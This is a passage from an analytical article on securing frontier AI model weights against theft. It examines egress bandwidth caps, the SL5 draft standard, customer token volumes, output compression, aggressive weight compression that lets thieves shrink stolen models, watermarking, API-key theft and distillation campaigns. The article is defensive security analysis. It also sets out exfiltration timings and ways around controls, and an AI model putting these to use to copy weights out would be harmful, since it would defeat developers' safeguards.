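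Neither Anthropic report gives the amount of data the limit lets out per day. Without that number and the company's response time, outsiders can't calculate whether the limit would protect a model. The limit may also have gaps, since the company said in 2025 that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general. Exceptions are a particular problem for an egress limit because a developer sometimes has to move terabytes of weights, for example to send a new model to the sites that will serve it. If engineers can suspend the limit for such a transfer, a thief who takes over the right account may be able to do the same.

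It is also unclear whether the limit covers copies on other companies' clouds. The 2025 report requires outside partners that host Anthropic's models to have equivalent security controls. It lists nine kinds, including audit logs and access approval but not egress limits, though the list may be incomplete. Anthropic has a separate cloud storage rule that prevents anyone from writing the weights to locations outside its security perimeter. A network limit may miss copies made that way, because data moving between two storage accounts in one cloud might never cross the developer's own network boundary.

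OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a different approach, a "deny-by-default egress policy" under which programs on its research systems can connect only to outside addresses that the company has approved. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had a similar policy for internet access and had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure. In August 2026, the company said it was adding isolated testing environments and more monitoring for its higher-capability models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, a news article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted.

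If a developer only restricts where data can be sent, an attacker who can reach an approved address and collect data from it can send the full weights there at the connection's top speed. A cap on volume would slow that transfer, but it would not stop someone from sending a small file to any address. Code and adapters are small, so the developer needs the destination rule to protect them even with a very strict cap. An air gap is stricter than both, but a model on an air-gapped network can't answer customers over the internet.

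### The draft standard for the strictest protection

The most demanding published proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. The name refers to a 2024 RAND Corporation report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites among its sources on egress limits. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security. The fifth, SL5, should withstand the most capable states. The task force says current best practice at frontier developers falls short of it.

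*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is the task force's first draft, written as additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the U.S. standards agency. One control in the catalogue, SC-7(10), is to prevent exfiltration. NIST's guidance on it covers all kinds of information and includes measures such as looking for unusual volumes of traffic and disconnecting unneeded network interfaces. It does not include a fixed cap on transfer speed, perhaps because most secrets are too small for one to help.

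The draft adds such a cap for weights by calling for hardware that limits how fast data can leave a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network that contains the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. The hardware should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", whereas Anthropic's limit gives the defender time to detect a theft. Organizations would still have to monitor traffic, but the cap would limit the loss if monitoring missed something. In Rinberg's terms, the cap alone has to make the theft slow, which requires a very low limit.

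The draft can propose this because its network is for developing, training and using models inside the company, and has no connection to outside networks through which to serve customers directly. Data that leaves an enclave enters a wider network that is itself air-gapped, so a thief would have to get it past a second barrier. The draft also describes ways to send less out of the enclave. Staff could remove the model's intermediate reasoning, combine results before sending them, or have the strongest model write only a high-level plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

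Thiergart and colleagues state that this defense assumes the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Where that is false, they say, the organization needs other controls. They don't say how low the cap should be, and the draft still lists the specific bandwidth thresholds under *Open Questions*. The draft has had input from people who run security at the companies it is meant for. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO, and a former Google DeepMind CISO, while noting that the thanks don't imply endorsement.

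The cap would also restrict the developer's own work. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and enclaves can't be directly networked to each other. Any transfer too large for the cap has to go on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and speculates that sites could instead exchange their updates once a day on physical media. Greenblatt similarly suggested in 2024 that finished weights be physically moved from the training data center to the one that serves customers. Under a strict cap, the developer's staff would therefore have to carry copies of the weights between buildings, and encryption protects those copies only from people who can't get the keys.

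## How low can the limit be set while customers are still served?

Customers set the floor for an egress limit, because a limit below the traffic they need would cut off paying users. Suppose the developer sets the limit exactly at that floor and a thief manages to use all of it. Then:

days to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ data customers need per day

A limit that lets a service send out 1 TB of answers a day could also let a thief copy a 1 TB model in one day. Developers don't make models larger just to protect them, so the practical ways to lengthen that time are to send fewer answers from each site and to send each answer in fewer bytes.

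Companies measure this traffic in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. A token averages about 0.7 words. Only the tokens a model writes count against the limit.

### Greenblatt's estimate for a future model

In a 2024 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave a reason to expect a favorable ratio. Under Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. If customers used the model for vastly more tokens than it was trained on, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected lifetime use of a company's best model to be at most 10 to 100 times its training tokens, and perhaps less than its training tokens.

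If a model processed as many tokens in use as in training, 20 per parameter, and each token took 0.1 bits to send, the total would be 2 bits per parameter. That is less than the 4 to 16 bits needed to store each parameter. At 100 times as many tokens, the total would be 200 bits per parameter, and the model's answers would take more bits than its weights even if it wrote only a tenth of those tokens.

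He also worked through an example for a hypothetical future model, GPT-6. He assumed that GPT-4 fills about 1 TB and that each generation has ten times as many parameters as the last, so GPT-6 would fill 100 TB. For traffic, he imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, the books would take up 10 TB. A thief who used all 10 TB to smuggle out weights would get a tenth of the model.

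The assumed size now looks far too high, since published sizes and outside estimates for current frontier models range from about 1 to 10 TB. The 10 TB of books is twice the size of a 5 TB model's weights.

Use has also grown quickly. Google's products process more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. If a tenth of those are output tokens, Google generates Greenblatt's 800 trillion in about two and a half months, though that total is spread across many different models.

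A lifetime cap smaller than the weights therefore looks infeasible for a popular public model. Greenblatt also concluded, more cautiously, that lifetime traffic would probably exceed the size of the weights by no more than a few orders of magnitude. That conclusion has held up better, but it only supports a limit that slows theft.

### How much text leaves each day

In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. A limit just high enough to let that text out would also let out a 1 TB model, the size he considered, in one day. He based the estimate on the marketplace OpenRouter, which handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At 2 bytes per token, he put that at 500 GB. He halved it to exclude tokens that models only read, then multiplied by four, guessing that OpenAI is four times as large.

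The 500 GB figure is an error, because a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each come to 2 TB. With that corrected, the other steps give 4 TB a day for OpenAI, and a thief would need six hours instead of a day to steal the 1 TB model.

However, models probably write much less than half of the tokens they process. Rinberg said "likely fewer" than half, and a commenter on the post inferred about 10% from OpenRouter's figures. In Rinberg's rough count for about 20 colleagues who use AI agents and other tools, the models took in 20 times as much data as they put out, which would make the share about 5%. At 10%, the corrected estimate for OpenAI is 0.8 TB a day, close to his starting estimate.

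The 2 bytes are roughly the size of the number that identifies a token in the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits per number, just over 2 bytes. Plain text takes roughly 4 bytes per token, so a developer that sends it would need about twice the allowance.

The same reader started from Google's July 2025 traffic of about 1 quadrillion tokens a month. If 10% of those are output tokens at 2 bytes each, the output is 7 TB a day, or 700 GB per data center if there are ten, which was a guess. The reader then extrapolated a 16-fold rise over the next eight months and settled on 1 to 10 TB per data center per day, with the size of the weights in the same range. Rinberg largely agreed.

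Google's later figures show slower growth. The company reported 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October, according to its *Q3 earnings call*. The 3.2 quadrillion of May 2026 is a little over three times the July figure, ten months later. If 10% of those tokens are output, they come to about 21 TB a day, or 2.1 TB for each of ten sites, so the reader's range still holds.

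Other companies and services publish token counts too. OpenAI's *DevDay 2025* (2025) gives 6 billion tokens a minute for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. That excludes ChatGPT. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put its model APIs at about 22 billion a minute. Here is what the counts imply at 2 bytes per token:

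| Service | Tokens processed per day | Text sent per day if 10% is output | If 50% is output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2025 | 1 trillion | 0.2 TB | 1 TB |
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7 TB | 8.6 TB |
| Google's model APIs, July 2026 | 32 trillion | 6.3 TB | 32 TB |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 105 trillion | 21 TB | 105 TB |

These figures probably overstate what customers receive. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than real usage. Models write a lot that customers don't need to see, including intermediate reasoning. Greenblatt would keep that reasoning inside the data center, and when a model drafts several answers and picks the best, he would send out only that one.

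The totals also cover every model a company offers. Pichai called the cheaper Flash models Google's "workhorse" series, so its largest model presumably handles a modest part of the traffic. A developer can use this to set a lower limit only if the largest model has its own boundary. If one limit covers both models, a thief can use the allowance meant for Flash's answers to exfiltrate the larger model's weights.

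### Several sites, video and growth

Dividing customers among sites lowers the limit relative to the model's size, because each site needs the whole model but handles only part of the traffic. If ten sites share 21 TB a day equally, the limit at each can be 2.1 TB a day. A thief inside one site would then need 18 hours to copy a model of Kimi K3's size and 2.4 days to copy a 5 TB model. If a single site served all the customers, the same thefts would take less than two hours and less than six hours.

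A thief who breaks into all ten sites can take a tenth of the weights from each and combine them into a full copy. Using ten sites also means guarding ten buildings and giving ten staffs access, which matters more for theft on a physical device than for theft over the network.

Images, audio and video raise the lowest workable limit. Assuming ordinary sizes, a 1 MB image uses as much of the allowance as 330 answers of 500 words, and a minute of video at 5 Mbit/s uses as much as 12,500. The methods that shrink text do little for video, which is already compressed. Demand is also growing. Pichai reported that the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day had risen 40% since Google launched a new video model in May 2026. Media can go on separate servers, outside the strict limit, when a different model makes them, but if the model worth stealing also makes the video, its servers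 have to send the video out.

The limit also needs spare room for spikes in demand. Rinberg agreed with a reader who raised this, but expected the extra room to stay within the same order of magnitude.

Customer traffic also grows. Google's API traffic rose from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter, so a limit set at the starting level would have blocked over a quarter of the traffic by the end. The developer has to either raise the limit every few months or set it higher from the start, which would let a thief steal the weights sooner.

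### Compressing text against a weaker model

Since text takes up most of the allowance for a chatbot or coding service, a developer can lower the limit by compressing it. Language models are good at this because they predict text. Given the words so far, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a method called arithmetic coding uses those probabilities to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes:

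bits needed for a token = −log₂(probability the model gave it)

A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode. One with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10.

The receiver needs the same probabilities to decode the message, so the same model has to run on both sides of the boundary. The strong model's weights must stay inside, so Greenblatt proposed using a weaker model that the developer could accept losing, such as an open one. The strong model writes the answer in the inner data center, and the weak model there encodes it. The outer data center decodes the message with its own copy of the weak model and passes the full answer to the customer.

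The saving depends on how well the weak model predicts the strong one. Greenblatt suggested training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and the strong one to give short answers that the weak one can predict. But the better the imitation, the more a thief gains by stealing the weak model, and the limit does not cover it.

In an early test for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger trained a small model on text written by a larger one. The small model could then encode new answers at under 1 bit per token, compared with about 17 bits uncompressed. The larger model always chose its most likely next token, which makes text easier to predict than a chatbot's usual output. The results improved with larger models, but Greenblatt thought the method was unlikely to reach his 0.1 bits without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books in his example would fill 100 TB, the size of the huge model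 he imagined and 20 times the size of a 5 TB one.

When messages carry so few bits, addressing information can take up most of the traffic. Chatbots show an answer as they write it, so the inner data center has to send it in small pieces. Ten tokens at 0.1 bits each hold 1 bit of content, while the addressing information on an ordinary internet packet takes at least 320 bits. To reduce this overhead, Greenblatt proposed bundling perhaps 128 customers' answers into each message and using a custom protocol with very short labels.

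### How far researchers have compressed real answers

Rinberg and his co-authors tested the approach on a larger scale in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They measured compressed size as a fraction of original size, counting the original at 15 to 17 bits per token. Their weak model was Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It compressed text from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of its original size, compared with 0.77 for gzip, a standard compression program.

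They then sorted the conversations by topic and trained an adapter for Mistral-7B on each of ten topics. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. Both sides have to use the same adapter, and they can agree on one without sending extra bits by choosing it based on the customer's question, which both already have. A program that chose this way picked the right topic only 55% of the time but still reached 0.10, partly because the wrong adapters also helped, with an average ratio of 0.13.

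A ratio of 0.09 is about 1.4 bits per token, which is 14 times Greenblatt's optimistic estimate. The ratio varied by topic, from 0.05 for role-play to 0.11 for general chat, and a second collection of conversations gave 0.10. The tests used only texts of at least 200 tokens, so they don't measure how well very short replies compress.

These methods return the exact original text, but the developer can save more by changing it. The researchers asked Claude Opus, the largest of the three Claude models they used, to rewrite its solutions to competition math problems as succinctly as possible. After arithmetic coding, the rewrites were 3.9% of the original size, or 3.4% when the model wrote ten versions and the researchers kept the shortest. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but the compressed size fell only by about half, because stock phrases such as "Step 1:" already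 took almost no data to send.

Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were clear or taught the reader anything, and customers who want an explanation may notice the difference.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

The most extreme method sends only ten bits per problem out of the data center. A small model outside, Claude Haiku in the tests, attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model inside, Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't have to be sent in, because the data center can run its own copy of Haiku to generate them. A typical Opus solution to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, takes about 18,000 bits, so the ratio of bits sent to bits in the full solution is 0.0006. Across eight test sets, the ratio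 ranged up to 0.0037.

The researchers counted how many of the problems that Haiku first got wrong, but a stronger model got right, it could solve after the ten answers. The share was 23% to 72% on easier test sets and 7% to 38% on harder ones. As a control, they had Haiku answer its own questions, which sends nothing across the boundary:

| Test set | Problems | Solved with Opus's answers | Solved with Haiku's own answers |
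|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 110 | 23% | 19% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28% | 29% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 37% | 28% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72% | 67% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| Competition math (AIME) | 34 | 7% | 11% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 38% | 36% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 8% | 7% |

Most of the gain came from making Haiku check its work. Opus's answers added more than five points on only two problem sets, one of which has 12 problems. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it could not in real use. Haiku solved 52% of the programming problems when Opus also wrote the questions, but an outer data center has no copy of Opus to write them.

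Raising the number of questions from ten to 100 brought small and inconsistent gains. Some problems don't suit the format. Rinberg gives the example of calculating the square root of 17 to several decimal places. A small model that can't do the calculation won't find the answer by asking yes-or-no questions.

### Days of protection

The table shows, for each ratio, how long a thief using the whole allowance would need to copy a full set of weights. The first column of times is for Rinberg's case of a 1 TB model and 1 TB of text a day. The second is for a model of Kimi K3's size at a site that sends 2.1 TB a day, as in the estimate from Google's traffic. The last is for Rinberg's example of a customer who runs a public model with a private 100 MB adapter and sends out 1 GB a day.

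| Method | Ratio | 1 TB model, 1 TB a day | 1.56 TB model, 2.1 TB a day | 100 MB adapter, 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 day | 18 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Gzip | 0.77 | 1.3 days | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| Weak model | 0.18 | 5.6 days | 4.1 days | 13 hours |
| Weak model with chosen adapters | 0.10 | 10 days | 7.4 days | 1 day |
| Short rewrites | 0.034 | 29 days | 22 days | 2.9 days |
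| Ten questions | 0.004 | 250 days | 186 days | 25 days |

Rinberg got 20 days for the rewrites by doubling the ten days before them. He used the weakest ratio, 0.004, for the question method.

Tenfold compression reduces the 1 TB of daily text to 100 GB. A limit of 100 GB a day gives a security team days to respond to a theft. Making the theft take two years would require a limit of about 1.4 GB a day, which allows 7 billion tokens of answers at the same compression. Google's APIs probably send out several hundred times as many.

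Gzip is available today but barely helps. Exact compression with a weak model is the strongest method that is close to ready. The main obstacle is that both copies of the weak model must produce identical probabilities, but the same model can give slightly different numbers on different chips. A tiny mismatch can garble everything after it. Restarting the code at regular intervals confines the damage to one block, but Rinberg and his co-authors still call the problem open. A developer could also add a short check to each message and resend garbled answers uncompressed. If 1% of answers had to be resent, the ratio would rise only from 0.10 to about 0.11.

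Short rewrites need the same decoding step and would be easy to add for customers who accept terse answers, but the researchers tested them only on math and programming problems. Rinberg considers silent errors unacceptable in most sensitive settings, so a developer would need a way to detect when a rewrite has lost something.

He says the question method isn't ready for production, and its 250 days of protection assume that it works for every answer. When it fails, the inner data center would have to send the answer by one of the other methods, and those answers would make up nearly all the traffic. If the question method worked for half of all answers and the rest were sent at a ratio of 0.10, the average ratio would be about 0.05, and the 1 TB model would have 20 days of protection.

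## Can a thief make do with less than the full file?

How long an egress limit delays a thief depends on the size of the smallest copy still worth having, which may be much smaller than the full file. Some thieves may also want a smaller model than the flagship, or may be able to get much of what the flagship offers without taking any weights.

### Copies that developers have already shrunk

Developers often run inference on 8-bit or 4-bit copies of the weights, which are half or a quarter the size of the 16-bit original. A thief who breaks into an inference server would then find the smaller copy. Anthropic's phrase "multi-terabyte model weights" could describe either the original or the smaller copy. If it refers to a 4 TB training checkpoint, the copy on the inference servers could be as small as 1 TB.

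A thief who can reach only the 16-bit checkpoint could shrink it in the same way, by storing the weights with fewer bits per parameter (quantization). Published methods keep most of a model's quality down to about 4 bits. A cautious developer should therefore set its daily transfer limit as if the weights took 4 bits per parameter, whatever format it uses. A model with 1 trillion parameters then counts as 500 GB, which a thief could send out in five days under a limit of 100 GB a day. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are already close to 4 bits per parameter, so ordinary quantization would shrink them very little.

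### How much further a thief could go

Ordinary quantization rarely goes far below 4 bits because the compressed model has to give customers good answers as soon as it is loaded. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Davis Brown of the University of Pennsylvania and three co-authors measured how much smaller a file this allows. They compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and then retrained them. They scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%, and compared them with AQLM, a leading method of ordinary quantization:

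| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score after retraining | MMLU score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The strongest result is for Qwen2-1.5B, which lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits, while AQLM at that size did no better than guessing. A model that started from random weights and got the same retraining scored 25.6, so the retraining did not simply teach the model the answers, and most of the original's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

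MMLU may understate the damage. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted ordinary web text. By my arithmetic from their figures, the 1.15-bit copy typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original.

Qwen2-7B fared much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits and falling below the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B. Its compressed file would take up about 1.3 GB. Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits scores higher and takes up only about 0.2 GB, so a thief would do better to take the smaller model. The comparison is not quite fair, because Qwen2-7B was retrained on 50 million tokens and Qwen2-1.5B on a billion. The larger model may compress badly or may only have needed more retraining.

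The paper describes the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. The compression is also smaller for a thief who starts from a copy the developer has already shrunk, at about sevenfold from 8 bits and fourfold from the 4.5 bits that Kimi K3's files average.

The first version of this work, Brown and Mazeika's 2024 paper *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed up to 16-fold compression. The 2026 paper claims up to 100-fold, and suggests that a 160-fold reduction, to 0.1 bits per parameter, may be possible for Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model.

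That last figure is an extrapolation. The researchers found that Llama's compressed weights still closely matched the originals at 0.1 bits, but they lacked the resources for a full evaluation of the model. The close match suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model would still work. When they tested Qwen2-1.5B at 0.58 bits, it lost eight points. They argue that larger models can be compressed further because they showed smaller weight errors at the same number of bits. If performance follows the same pattern, frontier models will compress better than anything in the table. But a model with 1 trillion parameters is more than 140 times the size of Qwen2-7B, and the paper tests models between those sizes only by weight error.

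Repairing a frontier model could also take a lot of computing power. Qwen2-1.5B needed about two thirds of a token of retraining per parameter. If the need grows in proportion to parameter count, a model with 1 trillion parameters would take about 670 billion tokens, roughly a thirtieth of the original training under the Chinchilla rule. Only a state or a company with a large computing cluster could manage that. But the researchers note that their billion tokens were only about 0.01% of Qwen2's training data, and if the need depends on that share instead, the repair would take much less computing power. Their experiments can't show which of these holds. The thief would also have to compress the model on the developer's own machines, and the developer might notice the computing power this uses. The researchers left this out of their estimates.

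### What compression does to the limit

Here is the effect on a model with 1 trillion parameters, under a limit of 100 GB a day:

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time to copy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 20 days | Common format for training |
| 8 | 1 TB | 10 days | Close to Kimi K2's published files |
| 4 | 500 GB | 5 days | Close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1.4 days | Result for Qwen2-1.5B |
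| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 3 hours | Extrapolation from weight error |

If the 1.15-bit result carried over, a security team that expected ten days would have less than a day and a half. To get the ten days back, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 14 GB a day. A team as slow as Capita's, which took 58 hours to isolate one computer, would need a limit below 60 GB a day instead of 414 GB.

Storing the weights at 1.15 bits would undo most of what a developer gains by compressing its answers. In Rinberg's example, the best lossless method of compressing text stretched the theft of a 1 TB model from one day to ten, and 1.15-bit storage would cut more than eight of those days. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg acknowledges that the approach works because text is "intrinsically more compressible than model weights", and he adds in a footnote that people do try to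 compress weights.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* concludes that compression could cut a theft from months to days. Its model of a theft assumes a 32-fold reduction in size, which the researchers themselves call extreme and which is more than twice what they achieved with little loss of quality. For planning purposes, compression to 4 bits per weight is nearly certain. A thief with a lot of computing power could plausibly reach about 1 or 2 bits, and a developer with a powerful adversary should probably allow for that. The evidence for 0.1 bits is not yet strong enough to justify designing a network around it.

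### Defenses built into the weights

The same researchers tested three ways for a developer to alter the weights themselves.

The simplest defence was to make the weights harder to compress. They trained a small Qwen model further, with a penalty that made its weights look more random, and its compressed size grew by 3 to 10%. For the 144 GB file, that is at most another 14 GB, which would take three and a half hours to transfer under a limit of 100 GB a day. The results were also noisy, so this hardly seems worth a developer's trouble.

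They also examined a scheme related to Greenblatt's idea of regularly shuffling the weights. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had proposed this scheme, and a way around it, in 2023. The researchers could easily undo the rearrangement for one layer of a model, but recovering the whole model at once was much harder. Shuffling would therefore give a thief extra work, but a developer shouldn't count on it to make stolen pieces useless.

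The third measure, a forensic watermark, identifies which copy leaked if the weights turn up elsewhere, but it does nothing to slow the theft. The developer hides a short code in each copy that records when and where it was made, down to the data center or server. Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single NVIDIA A100 chip. After training the model on another 1.2 million tokens, the researchers could still read the full code without errors.

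They consider this the most promising of the three because it is cheap and survives ordinary retraining. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The retraining in the test also ran for about 1/800 of the billion tokens they used to repair the compressed Qwen2-1.5B, and heavy compression discards much of the fine detail in which a watermark could be hidden. The developer can read the code only if it sees the stolen weights, so the watermark would reveal nothing if a foreign intelligence service kept its copy private. It would be most useful against a thief who sells or publishes the weights, since investigators could use it to decide which site's staff and systems to look at first.

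### Adapters and smaller models

Some valuable targets are small even without compression. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg estimated that a group of about 20 people working with AI tools sends out around 0.7 GB a day. If an upload limit allowed only that much traffic, a thief could copy the group's private adapter (10 to 200 MB) in 20 minutes to seven hours.

A limit designed for a frontier model is far too loose to protect an adapter. At 100 GB a day, a thief could send out a 200 MB adapter in under three minutes. Protecting a 100 MB adapter for ten days would take a limit of 10 MB a day, enough for about 3,300 answers of 500 words. This would suit a small office but not a commercial service. Adapters have some other protection because they work only with the model they were trained on, so an adapter for a private model is useless to a thief who doesn't also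 have that model.

Developers also sell smaller, cheaper versions of their best models. Few publish the sizes, but a model with 100 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each would take up 50 GB, which a thief could copy in 12 hours under a limit of 100 GB a day. The real limit would probably have to be higher, since cheaper models tend to handle much of a company's traffic. At 2.1 TB a day, the earlier estimate for one of ten Google sites, the copy would take 34 minutes.

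Anyone can already download Kimi K3, so a stolen model that is less capable would be of little use to most thieves. A heavily compressed copy of a frontier model therefore has to remain better than the best free model. As open models improve, the smallest copy worth stealing gets larger.

### Using the model where it is

An attacker can sometimes use a model without moving it. Greenblatt considered an attacker taking over the inference servers, but a stolen login is often enough. Customers' software usually connects to a model with an API key, a short string of characters that identifies the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group, who stole AI API keys in several intrusions. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

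No egress limit would have affected this theft, since the answers left as ordinary customer traffic. But the hackers got much less than they would have from the weights. Unlike a thief with the weights, they had to send their requests through the developer's service, where the developer could observe them and eventually cut them off. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity. Stolen access is a good substitute for the weights if a criminal needs a capable model for a few weeks, but a poor one if they want to remove its safeguards or keep it permanently.

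### Training a copy on the answers

A rival developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make the cheaper versions they sell. Distilling a competitor's model generally breaches the competitor's terms of service. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing this, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

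Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

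The reported numbers then grew. Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reports. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to ThePrint.

Even at that peak, the traffic would be small next to a typical egress limit. If each answer were 500 words long, 3 million answers would total about 9 GB, and the 16 million exchanges reported in February would total 48 GB, about a twentieth the size of a 1 TB model. Answers that included code or long reasoning would be larger, but even at ten times the length, the total would be less than half a terabyte. The limit would also have to let this traffic through whatever its size, because all of it goes to accounts that look like customers.

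OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign against the company's own models. The operators sought the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which OpenAI normally hides from customers. They did not break any encryption or compromise a database. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests for this reasoning from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, and it attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

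Most of these figures come from companies that have a commercial interest and have not published the underlying logs. The U.S. government supports the general accusation. CyberScoop reported that in a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and Moonshot has denied developing its models this way.

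It is less clear how closely a distilled copy matches the original. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports that, in earlier research, such copies usually performed significantly worse. Anthropic's main recent example suggests otherwise. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, which a U.S. government center judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that ability came from distillation rather than the company's own work. The method also requires the skill and hardware to train a large model, so it suits a rival developer much better than a criminal group.

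### Whether the substitutes will last

Developers are now trying to prevent distillation too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a drop of around 90 to 99% in the data distillers collect. The company keeps Claude's reasoning from moving between accounts, screens requests for attempts to extract it, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the screening wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, by Anthropic's count. The results come from the company's own evaluations, and it does not know how long the defenses will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

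The distillers may have moved elsewhere. Anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. People cited in the coverage said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the labs toward OpenAI, whose defenses they considered looser. No public technical evidence confirms this, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Tom's Hardware describes another route that is hard to block, in which companies buy logs of conversations that other people had with a model through legitimate accounts.

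The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. One explanation is that weights are hard to steal. Another is that rival developers, the remote actors with the most obvious motive, could get much of what they wanted more easily through distillation. If so, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence of how well file size protects the weights, and better defenses against distillation could make the weights more tempting to steal.

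The substitutes are least useful to a state that wants to run a frontier model at full strength on its own machines with the safeguards removed. Such a state would need the weights, but it is also the kind of thief most likely to have the computing power to repair a heavily compressed copy. The file's size is therefore a smaller obstacle to it than the published figure suggests.

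## Would a slow theft over the network be noticed?

An egress limit can stretch a theft from minutes to months, but the thief still gets the whole file unless someone notices the copying and stops it. A longer theft gives the defender more chances to do so. Davis Brown and his co-authors express this as a formula in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. The most important number in the formula is a guess, but the formula shows what the answer depends on.

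### The odds of going unnoticed

Their model covers a remote attacker who has taken over an inference server and has to send the weights out along with the service's normal answers. It excludes anyone who could copy the weights onto a USB drive. The theft takes T days:

T = size of the weights × fraction left after compression ÷ data the thief can send per day

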